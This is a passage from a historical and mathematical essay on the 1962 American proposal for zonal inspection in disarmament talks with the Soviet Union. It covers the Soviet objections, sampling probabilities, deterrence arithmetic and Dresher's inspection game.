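of the original force. This can never exceed a quarter, which it reaches when half the missiles have gone. Inspectors would therefore have at most 250 retained missiles within their reach at any one time, whereas full inspection from the start would expose all 1,000. For a government that feared giving away its targets, the difference was substantial.

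This would put the other side at a disadvantage in the early years, because much of the original force would still be in closed zones. The share surviving there is (1 − d)², or 81 percent after the first year and 49 percent after the third. Inspectors also could not reach any undeclared missiles in those zones. The Americans could accept this early in the process, as Stassen had accepted an uninspected remainder in 1957.

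### What the drafters left open

The outline introduces all these features with the words "This might be accomplished, for example", and its official summary has a similar phrase. The firm obligation was for the International Disarmament Organization to provide assurance about retained arms and secret activities. A state could have accepted that obligation and proposed another way of meeting it, and the United States had not bound itself to zones either. The zonal clause contains no numbers, whereas the outline's ten weapons categories specify aircraft weights and missile ranges. Kennedy called the outline the most comprehensive and specific set of disarmament proposals that any country had ever made, which was a fair description of the weapons categories but not of the zonal clause.

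The outline called only for "an agreed number of appropriate zones" in each state, so the parties would have had to settle the number. With ten zones, opening the first would expose about a tenth of a country's forces at once. With a hundred, the parties could match inspection to disarmament much more closely, but they would have many more boundaries to watch. The outline also did not explain what would make a zone appropriate. If the other side could object to a zone as inappropriate, the boundary quarrels of 1957 might have started again.

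The outline was just as vague about the schedule. An "agreed number" of zones would be inspected during Stage I, and the arrangements would then expand until they covered everything. The text would have allowed inspection of a twentieth of the zones in Stage I, or of more than half.

The clause specifies who would choose the zones but not how. It would allow either a lottery or a deliberate choice, and the method affects what inspectors can prove. It is also unclear what the choosers would know. States would send their zone totals to the International Disarmament Organization, whose Control Council would decide how to pass on information from verification to the other parties. A rival that saw the totals could immediately choose the most heavily armed zone.

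Like Sohn's plan, the clause had no obvious place for submarines, although the United States would have had to cut its submarine-launched Polaris missiles. American aircraft in Europe would have fallen into the host countries' zones, if those countries had zones. The clause applied only to parties "to which this form of verification was applicable" and did not name them.

The outline also did not specify what should happen if inspectors found more weapons than a state had declared. The nearest thing to a sanction was the rule for moving from one stage to the next. Stage II would begin only after a determination that states had carried out everything required in Stage I. Any permanent member of the Control Council that disagreed could have the stage extended by up to three months, after which the question would go to the Security Council, where the five permanent members had a veto. One unexplained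 missile base could have halted the process, or the state that owned it could have blocked any finding against it. The United States amended the rules on transition and on production allowances in August 1962 (Stevenson, *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*, 1962), but neither amendment dealt with zones.

### The Soviet draft of 15 March

The Soviet government had tabled its own text, a complete draft treaty with 48 articles, a month before the Americans. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Report to the United Nations Disarmament Commission* (1962) reproduces it. The first stage would take 15 months and eliminate every missile, aircraft, ship and gun that could deliver a nuclear weapon, as well as all submarines and all military bases abroad. The second stage, also 15 months long, would eliminate nuclear warheads, and the third would eliminate the remaining armed forces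 within a year. Including six months at the beginning to set up the inspectorate, the programme would take four years, as Khrushchev had proposed in 1959.

Article 2 contained the Soviet principle of control, under which each disarmament measure would come with the controls "necessary for verification of that measure". For conventional forces, Article 11 provided for inspectors at the places where troops were disbanded and their weapons destroyed. No article provided for counting the weapons of the units that remained. Only under Article 38, which was meant to stop states from rearming after disarmament was complete, would inspectors have access to any point in a country at any time and be able to set up a system of aerial photography. The Soviet declaration of 1959, which Potyarkin and Kortunov reprint in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (1986), had also allowed free access only after disarmament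 was complete.

The draft did allow a good deal of inspection before then. From the first stage, financial inspectors could examine military budget records. Inspection teams would examine every rocket before a peaceful launch, and governments would report all military flights within their borders. In the second stage, the inspectorate could enter any enterprise that mined nuclear raw materials or used fissile material. The Soviet government was therefore willing to admit inspectors to many known sites while the country was still armed, but not to let them search for unknown ones.

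The Soviet plan partly avoided the quarrel over retained arms because it required states to destroy all their nuclear missiles within 15 months, leaving no legal ones to count. But inspectors would still have had to search for hidden missiles, and the draft gave them no general right to do so until the third stage ended, 27 months later. In the meantime, a government with a secret stock could have kept it while its rival gave up first its nuclear warheads and then its army.

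The two governments also proposed different inspectorates, although both called theirs the International Disarmament Organization. The Soviet version had a conference and a control council but no Administrator. Its staff would come from people whom governments recommended, with adequate representation for each of the "three existing groups of States", meaning the Western, communist and non-aligned countries. The Americans wanted a single chief executive with enough authority to act impartially.

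Later in 1962 the Soviet Union moved closer to the American plan on what to cut. In July it replaced its rule on conventional weapons with a 30 percent reduction of every type in the first stage, which matched the American cut in tanks and guns. In September it agreed that it and the United States could each keep a small number of intercontinental missiles on their own territory until the end of the second stage. These concessions made the question of retained arms harder to avoid, because the Soviet plan now left both countries with missiles as well as tanks and guns. The Soviet delegation did not change the paragraph of Article 11 that sent inspectors to the places of destruction, and only the American plan provided for checking the 70 percent of tanks and guns left after the first stage.

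## Soviet objections at Geneva and the Western replies

Soviet delegates at Geneva repeatedly attacked the inspection of retained arms but seem to have said little about zones. Zorin made the main charge on 16 April 1962, two days before Dean presented the American outline, and repeated it on 24 April. He said the United States wanted control over armaments, whereas the conference was meant to arrange control over disarmament. Finkelstein quotes the Soviet description of the American proposals as a "legalized system of international espionage".

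The espionage charge applies to any plan that lets inspectors see weapons a state may keep, whether in one zone or everywhere. An objection specific to zones would have to explain what was wrong with opening the country bit by bit. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, write that Moscow rejected the zonal plan as "inspection prior to disarmament" and hence as espionage. But the meeting they cite took place on 16 April, before the zonal clause had reached the committee. Zorin may have been thinking of the sampling that Home and Rusk had praised in March, or he may have been restating the general rule.

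No Soviet delegate seems to have answered the zonal clause in detail at Geneva. In late July, three months after Dean presented it, the American ambassador in Moscow complained privately to Khrushchev that the Soviet government had still not given it serious consideration. Khrushchev's response was the nearest thing to a proper Soviet reply.

### Control over armaments

Macovescu, the Romanian delegate, took up Zorin's charge on 5 June (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Forty-Ninth Meeting*, 1962). He said only briefly that control "not over disarmament but over armaments" was unacceptable, for reasons his side had often explained. The rest of his speech shows more clearly why inspection looked dangerous from the East. Under the American plan, states would keep all their nuclear weapons and 70 percent of the means of delivering them after the first stage,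 and would still have some of both at the end of the second. Nobody could tell him how long the whole process would take, and he quoted Foster's remark about the last stage that "we are not wise enough to appraise how long that will be". He also thought that the rules for moving from one stage to the next gave any great power several chances to stop disarming and return to the arms race.

Macovescu did not connect these complaints to inspection, but together they make the best case for his side. A state that has scrapped 30 percent of its missiles can build new ones if the treaty collapses, but the other side will still know where the remaining 70 percent are. If disarmament had stopped after three years, the Soviet Union would have had a smaller force, its rival would have known more about where that force was, and both would still have had their warheads. Finkelstein thought the first stage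 tolerably safe, because a state could fall behind by less than 10 percent in any one year if the other side cheated. That is a fair estimate of the risk in weapons, but it leaves out the information a state gives away.

The Soviet government had made a related argument in May 1955. According to Clemens and Griffiths, it held that states distrusted each other too much to open the industries on which their security depended. An agreement that claimed to provide for such inspection would create "a false sense of security", because a government could still make nuclear weapons where inspectors would not find them. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said that it was possible to have controllers without having control. On this view, inspectors would locate ordinary bases, which the other side could then target, but would still miss the hidden weapons.

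Dean answered on 18 April that "the nature of the obligation" determines what control is necessary. A promise to cut arms by a percentage therefore required counting those that remained. Finkelstein found it hard to see how anyone could reasonably quarrel with this, and the logic is sound. Dean's principle still left the Soviet Union free to choose obligations that were easier to check, and it tried to do so for missiles by proposing in its draft to abolish them all in the first stage.

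The Soviet delegation gave up much of that defence on 16 July, when it accepted a 30 percent cut in conventional arms. The Soviet draft, attached to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen* (1962), already required states to supply whatever information about their forces and armaments was needed for each stage's measures. The Soviet government could therefore hardly refuse to declare its tanks and guns. Its remaining objection was to letting anyone check the declaration against the weapons still in service.

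Godber noticed another weak point in the Soviet position. Zorin had accepted on 16 April that inspectors should have access to factories that had once made delivery vehicles, to prevent any "clandestine resumption" of production, and Godber presumed that he would accept the same for other weapons. Zorin could have replied that a factory which has stopped making missiles has few secrets left compared with a working missile base. That reply would have been consistent with Khrushchev's account of the stages, but it would have considerably narrowed the charge of espionage, to an objection to foreigners at particular places and times. In 1960, according to Clemens and Griffiths, Zorin had even said that his government would consider aerial observation over part of the Soviet Union to verify limited measures.

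### A tenth for a tenth

Godber gave the simplest defence of the zonal clause on the day Dean presented the outline. According to the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, he explained that once states had eliminated 10 percent of their armaments, the other side would choose 10 percent of the zones to open to inspection. Once they had eliminated 20 percent, 20 percent of the zones would be open. The share of zones open to inspection would never exceed the share of armaments eliminated, which was the principle the Soviet delegation cared about most.

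Zorin had said that he was ready to study other states' proposals, and Godber asked him to study this one. If the Soviet delegation still disliked it, Godber said, it had an obligation to suggest something else. He said that merely describing the verification of retained arms as espionage put the other delegations "in an impossible position". He again suggested that a sub-committee might examine the problem.

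This was a strong answer to the Soviet slogan "no more control than there is disarmament", which had been a debating point for years. Godber turned it into a formula that the zonal plan could satisfy exactly. But he was offering more than the American text, which fixed no ratio and opened declared arms factories in every zone to inspection. Zorin doesn't seem to have asked for Godber's formula in writing, though it would have given him a firm limit on early inspection. The Americans would have found it awkward to refuse, since their own ambassador later used the same ratio in Moscow.

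Seven weeks later, on 8 June, Dean gave a speech that was mainly about a nuclear test ban (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Fifty-Second Meeting*, 1962). He said that the Americans had tried to meet the Soviet preoccupation with secrecy by proposing zonal inspection, but had "apparently been unsuccessful so far". He thought that the Soviet Union had less secrecy than it imagined, and that the Americans had done everything possible to keep spying out of their inspection plans. But he accepted that the Soviet fear might be real. He said that it was in some ways as old as the Soviet state, and that any treaty would have to take it into account.

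Dean's remarks on nuclear testing also explained, perhaps unintentionally, why an equal exchange of inspections looked unequal to Moscow. He said that an American government that wanted to test in secret would have to get past a free press and citizens who could travel where they liked, so Soviet leaders had little reason to worry about American cheating. He thought it quite possible that they really were unworried. If so, inspectors in the United States would have told Moscow little that it could not learn from American newspapers, whereas inspectors in the Soviet Union would have told Washington a great deal. Godber's formula balanced inspection of the Soviet Union against Soviet disarmament, but it did not address this difference in how much each side would learn.

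### Khrushchev's objections to zones

The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, raised the plan with Khrushchev on 25 July 1962, two days before he left his post in Moscow. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces his report. Thompson said he could not understand why the Soviet government had not seriously considered zonal inspection, which the Americans had designed to respect Soviet secrecy and to link the amount of inspection to the amount of disarmament. He thought the Soviet attachment to secrecy rested on an outdated analysis. Citing Telstar, a communications satellite launched that month, he told Khrushchev that the world was shrinking and that secrecy was a wasting asset.

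Khrushchev conceded that his government might give secrecy too much importance, but said that the American military was obsessed with getting ever more information. On the zones, he said that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases, and that the Americans knew where they were and could easily arrange to inspect them all. Thompson replied, using Godber's ratio, that if states disarmed by 30 percent in the first stage, inspectors could enter only 30 percent of the zones, but Khrushchev did not seem convinced.

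Thompson also pointed out that the Soviet Union would still have 70 percent of its missiles at the end of that stage. Khrushchev replied that the Americans would have to know the total to know what a 30 percent reduction was. Thompson said that this would not involve inspecting all the missiles, but Khrushchev dismissed the argument.

He was right to do so, because Thompson had answered a different question. The yearly declarations would have revealed the Soviet total no matter how many zones stayed closed.

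His complaint about percentages was not entirely consistent, because nine days earlier his own delegation had accepted the 30 percent cut in conventional arms, which raised the same difficulty for tanks. Perhaps he thought the Soviet Union could safely reveal how many tanks it had but not how many missiles. He told Thompson that the essence of the disarmament problem was that the Americans wanted to take away the weapon with which the Soviet Union could hit them while keeping their overseas bases for use against it. That complaint was about the order of the cuts, so no inspection rule could have met it.

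### Three zones and nine-tenths of the missiles

Thompson's reply about the rocket bases was correct if one counts zones, but could easily have been wrong if one counts missiles. Suppose a country has ten zones and 100 missiles, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 missiles in four of the zones and none in the other six. Each year it destroys ten missiles, taking the same proportion from every base, and opens one more zone under Godber's rule. Its rival has seen the zone totals, or has good photographs, and always picks the closed zone with the most missiles. The table compares this country with one that has spread its missiles evenly across its zones.

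| Time | Missiles left | In open zones, if spread evenly | In open zones, if clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 90 | 9 | 36 |
| After two years | 80 | 16 | 56 |
| After three years | 70 | 21 | 63 |

After three years the country has destroyed 30 percent of its missiles and opened 30 percent of its zones, as Godber promised. Inspectors can reach 90 percent of its remaining missiles.

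The damage depends on how strong the rival is. Suppose both countries have kept to the treaty, and the rival, which began with 500 missiles, still has 350. If the other country's missiles are spread evenly, the rival knows the exact location of 21, and a surprise attack that destroyed them all would leave 49 to strike back. If they are clustered, the rival knows the exact location of 63 and can aim five missiles at each, and only seven would survive.

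Redrawing the ten zones would help the state only a little, because it can't cut a base in half. With four bases, the three fullest zones must contain at least three-quarters of the missiles. More generally, if a state has b missile bases, fewer than its number of zones, a well-informed rival that chooses k zones (with k no larger than b) can reach a share of the missiles of at least

k / b

The problem shrinks as b grows. A country with missiles at dozens of sites could divide them evenly and keep exposure close to 30 percent, so Godber's rule favoured the side with missiles at more sites.

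Dividing the country into smaller zones would make things worse. With a hundred zones, a tenth would be ten zones in the first year, enough to cover all four bases at once. Very large zones would work better. In the example, the state could draw just two, one containing the bases with 40 and 10 missiles and the other those with 30 and 20. Under a strict reading of Godber's rule, neither zone would open until half the missiles had gone. That would have suited Khrushchev, but the West could hardly have accepted it, because inspectors would have had no zone to enter throughout Stage I.

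A lottery would have prevented the rival from choosing the zones, though drawing three zones out of ten would still have had a 30 percent chance of including the one with 40 missiles. But the American text did not guarantee a lottery, and Finkelstein expected governments with advanced intelligence to use what they knew to steer the inspectors.

Clustering mattered in 1962 because the Soviet intercontinental force was small. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had concluded, with the help of satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Khrushchev's reference to a "limited number" of bases was accurate. His objection would have been much weaker for tanks or aircraft, which were in far more places.

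### What secrecy was still worth

One difficulty with Khrushchev's argument is that the Americans could direct inspectors to the rocket bases only if they already had a good idea where the bases were, in which case the inspectors would not be revealing the targets. Finkelstein made the general point in November 1962 that the risk of letting inspectors into strategic sites depends on what each side already knows. American U-2 spy planes had apparently collected a great deal of information, and he thought it likely that some of the unidentified American satellites in orbit were taking photographs. He considered it possible, "and perhaps more likely" than the reverse, that the United States already knew a good deal about Soviet forces.

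Khrushchev told Thompson that his own people had shown him such photographs of an airfield, factories and even individual planes. But the photographs did not show what the planes were for or what the factories made, and a government could camouflage a rocket base like anything else. Photographs might therefore have been good enough to guide the choice of a zone, but inspectors would still have had much to discover inside it.

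Finkelstein added that satellites were better at finding fixed installations than at providing the up-to-the-minute information an attacker would need. He thought this fortunate, because it let each side follow the other's build-up over time without making a surprise attack much easier. He also expected missile submarines to slow the decline of secrecy.

Three days after the conversation, Thompson wrote to Washington from Copenhagen that he believed Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. But he thought it was probably more important to Khrushchev to "conceal his relative weakness". Thompson's explanation fits the argument over percentages better than the argument over bases. If a country has very few missiles, its most valuable secret may be that most of its territory contains none, and inspectors would reveal this every time they opened an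 empty zone.

Washington had largely worked out this secret already, but only as an estimate. An American officer planning an attack on 25 launchers had to allow for others that the satellites had missed, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. A Soviet declaration, confirmed zone by zone, would have removed much of his doubt. That doubt protected the Soviet Union even after its missiles had become easy to photograph, which is the strongest reason to think Khrushchev still had something to lose.

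Secrecy also had drawbacks for the Soviet Union. Thompson told Khrushchev that people naturally fear the unknown, and that Soviet secrecy led the American military to prepare for threats that might not exist. An opponent that overestimates a country's forces may be less willing to attack, but it may also build more weapons, and the Soviet Union was poorly placed to win an arms race. Khrushchev would not admit that the arms race was a heavy expense, and insisted that his country would fulfil its seven-year economic plan with or without disarmament. Thompson took the boast as a sign that the opposite was true.

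Military calculations probably do not fully explain the Soviet objections. Finkelstein thought that secrecy was essential to the way communist countries were governed. Full inspection would have changed how the Soviet Union was governed as well as the balance of forces, so it was not surprising that Moscow was in no hurry to agree. Zones would only have postponed this difficulty, since the whole country would have been open in the end. Even a perfect answer to the problem of clustered missiles would not have removed it.

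Thompson suggested that the United States might change Khrushchev's mind by letting him know, once the Berlin crisis had passed, how good its intelligence was. He thought this might bring progress on general disarmament. It could also have had the opposite effect. Proof that the Americans had found the rocket bases would have weakened the case for hiding them, but it would also have confirmed that the Americans could choose the right zones to inspect. Finkelstein saw some value in leaving Moscow uncertain, because a government that does not know how much its rival can see has more reason to keep its promises.

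### The turn to partial measures

The committee acted only by unanimity, so a proposal could easily remain unresolved. Delegates could not vote the zonal plan down or adopt it over Soviet opposition. By 1 June 1962 they had held 46 plenary meetings and discussed the first two stages of disarmament, according to the co-chairmen's report. They had produced a working draft of the preamble with alternative wordings and were still working on the treaty's general obligations.

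The delegates spent more and more of their time on a nuclear test ban, which had its own sub-committee of American, British and Soviet representatives. The quarrel there shows how far the zonal plan was from anything Moscow would accept. The Western powers wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors to determine whether they were earthquakes or explosions. Rusk had told the conference in March that these visits could cover at most one part in 2,000 of Soviet territory in a year, with Soviet observers and transport. A zone containing a tenth of the country would have been 200 times that limit.

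Soviet negotiators called even the smaller scheme espionage. Tsarapkin, who represented the Soviet Union in the test-ban talks, said his government now had to concern itself with military reconnaissance and could not accept international control that permitted it. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* also records him saying that inspectors could be espionage agents. He proposed relying on each country's own instruments. Godber asked what would happen if governments disagreed about an event, and Tsarapkin suggested they might exchange data and consult.

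On 1 August Alva Myrdal of Sweden urged the nuclear powers to start with measures that needed no inspectors. Her speech, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), called for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere and outer space, and she hoped under water as well, since other countries could detect these from a distance. She said agreement should be within immediate reach on tests that raised no fear of "espionage". She would let the powers set a future date for stopping, such as 1 January 1963. Before her speech, most of the committee's effort had gone into a wider ban that included underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

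The Soviet position on inspectors then softened slightly. By April 1963 Moscow had accepted two or three visits a year to check on underground tests, while the Western powers, who had once demanded twenty, were asking for seven. Macovescu defended the Soviet figure in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament on 22 April (*Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Twenty-Third Meeting*, 1963). He argued that distant instruments were sufficient and that the Soviet concession was strictly political. Even so, a government that had said inspectors could be spies was now willing to admit a few while still fully armed. The number of visits and the places inspectors could go evidently mattered more to it than the principle of admitting them.

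Macovescu also admitted that the committee had not reached even one partial agreement since it resumed work in February. The two sides never agreed on a number between three and seven. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty much like the one Myrdal had wanted. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, left underground tests legal, and needed no inspectors.

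General and complete disarmament stayed on the committee's agenda, and Clemens and Griffiths record that from 1963 the delegates divided their meetings between that subject, the test ban and smaller measures to reduce tension. But the zonal plan was useful only if states were making deep cuts and wanted to check the weapons that remained, and a test ban involved no cuts. The Soviet Union did not accept foreign inspection of its forces in the field until 1986, long after the plan had dropped out of the negotiations.

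## How much a sample of zones can prove

Khrushchev feared that zonal inspection would reveal too much to the Americans, but the American military feared that it would not reveal enough. The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for comments on the US outline on 17 April 1962, the day before Dean presented it in Geneva, and again on 8 May. The Chiefs replied to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, that there was "no evidence" that the zonal system "as presently conceived" would meet American security needs. They thought that disarming without fully verifying retained arms would endanger the country, and that Soviet hostility to inspection was no reason to accept less.

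The Chiefs did describe a zonal system that might work. It would need a well-trained team that could inspect any zone quickly and without obstruction, and that was "fully loyal to the side desiring this inspection". The outline did not meet the loyalty condition, because it gave the work to the International Disarmament Organization. The Chiefs had "grave misgivings" about this, and pointed to the failure of international control bodies in Korea, Vietnam and Laos. Finkelstein, who liked the zonal plan much more than they did, also thought that the two sides could inspect each other just as effectively as an international inspectorate could, and more easily than they could agree on one.

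The Chiefs were right about the lack of evidence, since nobody had tried the system. But their conditions all concern what happens after someone has picked a zone. The number of zones open to inspectors matters at least as much, because even a perfect team can't find a missile in a zone it isn't allowed to enter.

### Six zones out of twenty

Suppose a country has N zones and has hidden missiles in m of them. A lottery picks k zones for inspection. Assume for now that inspectors find everything in the zones they enter. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, there are C(N, k) possible results of the lottery, and C(N − m, k) of them miss every zone that contains hidden missiles. The chance of finding at least one hidden missile is therefore

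1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

A country with 20 zones that opens them in step with its disarmament, as Godber proposed, will have destroyed 30 percent of its arms and opened six zones by the end of Stage I. There are 38,760 ways to pick six zones from 20. If the country has hidden missiles in two zones, 18,564 of those ways miss both, so the inspectors have a 52 percent chance of finding some of them. The table gives the chance for other cases.

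| Zones open | Missiles hidden in 1 zone | In 2 zones | In 3 zones | In 5 zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (after one year) | 10% | 19% | 28% | 45% |
| 6 (end of Stage I) | 30% | 52% | 68% | 87% |
| 13 (end of Stage II) | 65% | 89% | 97% | over 99% |

A government that wants to hide 60 missiles should put them all in one zone. Inspectors with six open zones will find 18 on average wherever the missiles are, but using a single zone gives the government a 70 percent chance of hiding them all. If it spreads them over five zones, inspectors will very likely find some, and a single illegal missile is enough to show that it is cheating. Sohn's original plan instead encouraged states to spread out their arms, because a state that concentrated them risked losing most of them at once.

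Sampling works much better against cheating that has to go on in many places. If a government understated its forces in every zone, inspectors would find evidence in the first zone they opened. Building new missiles in secret also takes many sites. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, a study of what inspectors could realistically check, Melman (1958) put the number of parts in a long-range missile at 20,000 to 30,000. He argued that a secret programme would have to escape notice at many points at once, while inspectors would need to succeed at only a few. A missile's computer would be of little use to them because any good radio supplier sold its components, but its gyroscopes needed machine tools that only a few factories could make. If a secret programme left recognisable traces in five zones, inspectors in six zones would have an 87 percent chance of finding it.

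A random sample of zones is weakest against missiles built before the treaty, because a government only has to store them. In *Arms Control Agreements*, a study that began as a contract for the US disarmament agency, Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues (1968) cite a similar judgement that, with suitable inspection, secret production of large rockets might be less dangerous than a hidden stock of old ones.

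By the end of Stage II, 13 of the 20 zones are open, and the chance of finding missiles hidden in a single zone has risen to 65 percent. Finding them also matters more by then, because a country that began with 1,000 missiles may keep only 350. Sixty hidden missiles would add 17 percent to that force, compared with 9 percent at the end of Stage I. Even with 19 zones open, the chance of finding them is only 95 percent.

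### Searches that miss and missiles that move

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that nothing goes wrong inside an open zone. For missiles hidden in one zone, a more realistic estimate is

(k / N) × u × s × r

where u is the chance that the missiles are still there when the team arrives, s is the chance that the team then finds them, and r is the chance that the inspectorate reports the find. The Chiefs' conditions would improve all three of these figures. Speed raises u, training and free access raise s, and loyalty raises r. If each is 80 percent, the overall chance with six open zones falls from 30 percent to about 15, and with 13 it falls from 65 to about 33. But if the Chiefs had got everything they asked for, six open zones would still have given them only 30 percent.

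Whether moving hidden missiles helps the government depends on when it moves them. Suppose the lottery opens two more zones each year, and the government moves its missiles from one closed zone to another before each draw. The missiles escape the first draw with a chance of 18/20, the second with 16/18 and the third with 14/16. Their chance of escaping all three is 14/20, or 70 percent, the same as if they had stayed where they were. Moving the missiles after a draw is far more useful. If the government can always empty the chosen zone before the inspectors get there, u is zero, and the inspectors will find nothing as long as any closed zone is left.

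Once a zone is open it stays open, so inspectors can search it again. A team with an even chance of finding a hidden depot in one search has a 75 percent chance of finding it in two, provided the searches are independent. Often they would not be, because if a team's instruments miss a bunker one year, the same instruments will probably miss it the next.

The zonal plan also assumes that inspectors do better to search a few areas thoroughly than to search the whole country lightly. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a game-theoretic study of how to divide inspectors between two parties, supports this assumption if each extra unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the last. Inspectors should then concentrate on one party, chosen at random. If each extra unit adds less than the last, they should divide their effort between the two.

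The same reasoning applies to two zones. Suppose a full team has a 60 percent chance of finding a depot if it searches the right zone. If the team picks one of the two zones at random, its overall chance is 30 percent. Splitting the team between the zones is worse if half a team has a 20 percent chance of finding the depot in the right zone, and better if half a team has a 40 percent chance. Searching forests for buried missiles probably takes a large force before it finds much, which favours the zonal plan. Aerial photography may well favour spreading the effort across zones.

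Nobody knew how much effort an adequate search would take. Wainhouse and colleagues estimated that checking a freeze on missile numbers in a country with 100 declared factories would take a total of 755 to 1,970 people, depending on working shifts and on who provided transport and other support. But they left the number of inspections at undeclared factories "undetermined".

### How much detection is enough

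A clean sample of six zones is weak evidence that a country is hiding nothing. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the Soviet Union has hidden missiles in one of its 20 zones. If inspectors search six zones perfectly and find nothing, the official should still put the chance at 41 percent. After 13 clean zones, the chance is still 26 percent, which falls far short of the "positive verification" that the Chiefs wanted.

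According to Wainhouse and colleagues, the United States said it wanted "reasonable or adequate assurance, not foolproof assurance". They found it hard to see how the inspectorate could give any assurance about retained arms unless it could move freely through the whole territory. They thought the United States recognised this difficulty when it suggested spot and random checks for hidden arms, which would involve only a relatively small part of a country.

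Inspection can also prevent cheating without proving that there is none. If P is the chance of detection, G is what a government gains from a successful violation, and L is what it loses if inspectors catch it, cheating doesn't pay on average when

P × L > (1 − P) × G

With two zones open, P is 10 percent, so the loss must be more than nine times the gain. With six zones, the loss must be more than 2.3 times the gain, and with 13, only a little more than half the gain. If faulty searches and late arrivals cut P for six zones to 15 percent, the loss must be more than about 5.7 times the gain.

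The gain depends on how many missiles each side still has. Melman estimated that it would take 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate one of the biggest countries, assuming that half of them failed or were shot down. Building that many would take 40,000 to 80,000 years of labour. He concluded that foolproof inspection was impossible, but also unnecessary because inspectors only had to make a violation of that size extremely difficult. A hidden stock matters more as legal arms disappear, so the small samples of the early years might be enough to deter cheating, but the last years would need near certainty.

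The loss depends on what other governments do after inspectors find something, and the outline offered little beyond a halt to the process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to use the threat of a halt more firmly, by treating the first phase as a trial period in which the Soviet Union would have to demonstrate good faith before the United States went any further. A government that wanted further American cuts would have had a lot to lose by cheating, but one that had signed only to gain time would have had so little to lose that no sample of zones would have deterred it.

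Later analysts built this reasoning into their models. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) treats deterrence as a central purpose of inspection, and separates the question of how to design a system from the question of how much to spend on it. Negotiators of the zonal plan would have had to settle both questions together, because the number of open zones determined both the amount of inspection and its effectiveness.

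### Choosing by lot or by intelligence

A government might do better by using spies and satellites to choose zones than by holding a lottery. Finkelstein pointed out that the outline allowed either method. If the government picks six zones out of 20, it beats the lottery whenever its chance of including the zone with the violation is above 30 percent. That standard is not demanding, because a secret missile depot needs roads, guards and fuel, and some of these would probably show up in photographs.

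Relying on photographs is dangerous because the other side can influence what they show. Schelling and Halperin's warning about false clues applies here. A government that knows how its rival reads photographs can build a suspicious fence in an empty zone. If the rival relies entirely on such evidence to choose zones, decoys could bring the chance of detection close to zero, but they can't affect a choice made by lottery.

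Combining the two methods limits the harm that decoys can do. Suppose the rival picks three zones by intelligence and draws three more by lot from the other 17. If its intelligence has a 60 percent chance of including the guilty zone among the first three, the chance of detection is 67 percent. If decoys have fooled the rival completely, the three zones drawn by lot still give it an 18 percent chance. Drawing all six zones by lot would give it a 30 percent chance in both cases, so the mixture is probably the better choice unless the rival strongly suspects that it is being fooled.

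Another drawback of guided choice is that it shows the inspected government which of its secrets the other side already knows, which helps that government hide the next depot better. Given Khrushchev's fears for his rocket bases, a lottery would also have been easier to defend in Geneva, though it was less likely to find a single zone containing a violation than a well-informed government would have liked.

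American officials at first took little account of national intelligence when they planned inspection. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's official history of the Johnson years, early studies expected inspectors on the ground to provide all the assurance needed. This required inspection so intrusive that the agency doubted any government would accept it. Its later studies relied more on what the United States could see for itself. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, said the country might have to depend on its own capabilities to verify an agreement on strategic weapons.

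The same change would have made a small sample of zones more useful. If satellites had a 30 percent chance of spotting a hidden depot in a closed zone, and inspectors in six open zones had a 30 percent chance of reaching it, the two together would have a 51 percent chance of finding it. The change would also have made the zones less important, since a government with very good satellites would have had less need to send inspectors into them.

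### Dresher's inspection game

Schelling and Halperin, in the passage that Finkelstein quotes, also point out that once inspectors have used all their visits for the month or the year, the other side can cheat safely until the next period begins. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Melvin Dresher (1962), a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, worked out how inspectors should ration their visits. His inspector may examine only a fixed number of events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests, and the other side may tamper with what there is to examine.

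von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, sets out Dresher's game in a modern form. An inspector has k inspections to use over n periods, and k is smaller than n. The other side can commit one violation in any period it likes, and it sees each inspection once it has taken place. If the violation and an inspection fall in the same period, the inspector catches the violator and the game ends. The inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one, and 0 if there is none.

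The shortest version has two periods and one inspection. An inspector who always inspects in the first period leaves the second free, and one who always waits leaves the first free. The inspector therefore has to be unpredictable. Let p be the chance of inspecting in the first period. If the other side violates at once, the inspector's average score is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If the other side waits, it can see whether the inspector has used the inspection. It violates in the second period only if the inspection has been used, so the average score is −p. The inspector does best when the two scores are equal, which happens when p is 1/3. The average score is then −1/3 whatever the other side does.

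The other side's best plan is also to violate in the first period with probability 1/3. The inspector then catches a violation one time in nine and misses one four times in nine, and no violation occurs the other four times. The inspector is more likely to save the inspection than to use it early, because an unused inspection still deters violations.

Longer games can be solved by working backwards from the last period. Dresher proved that the inspector's average score is

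−C(n − 1, k) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)]

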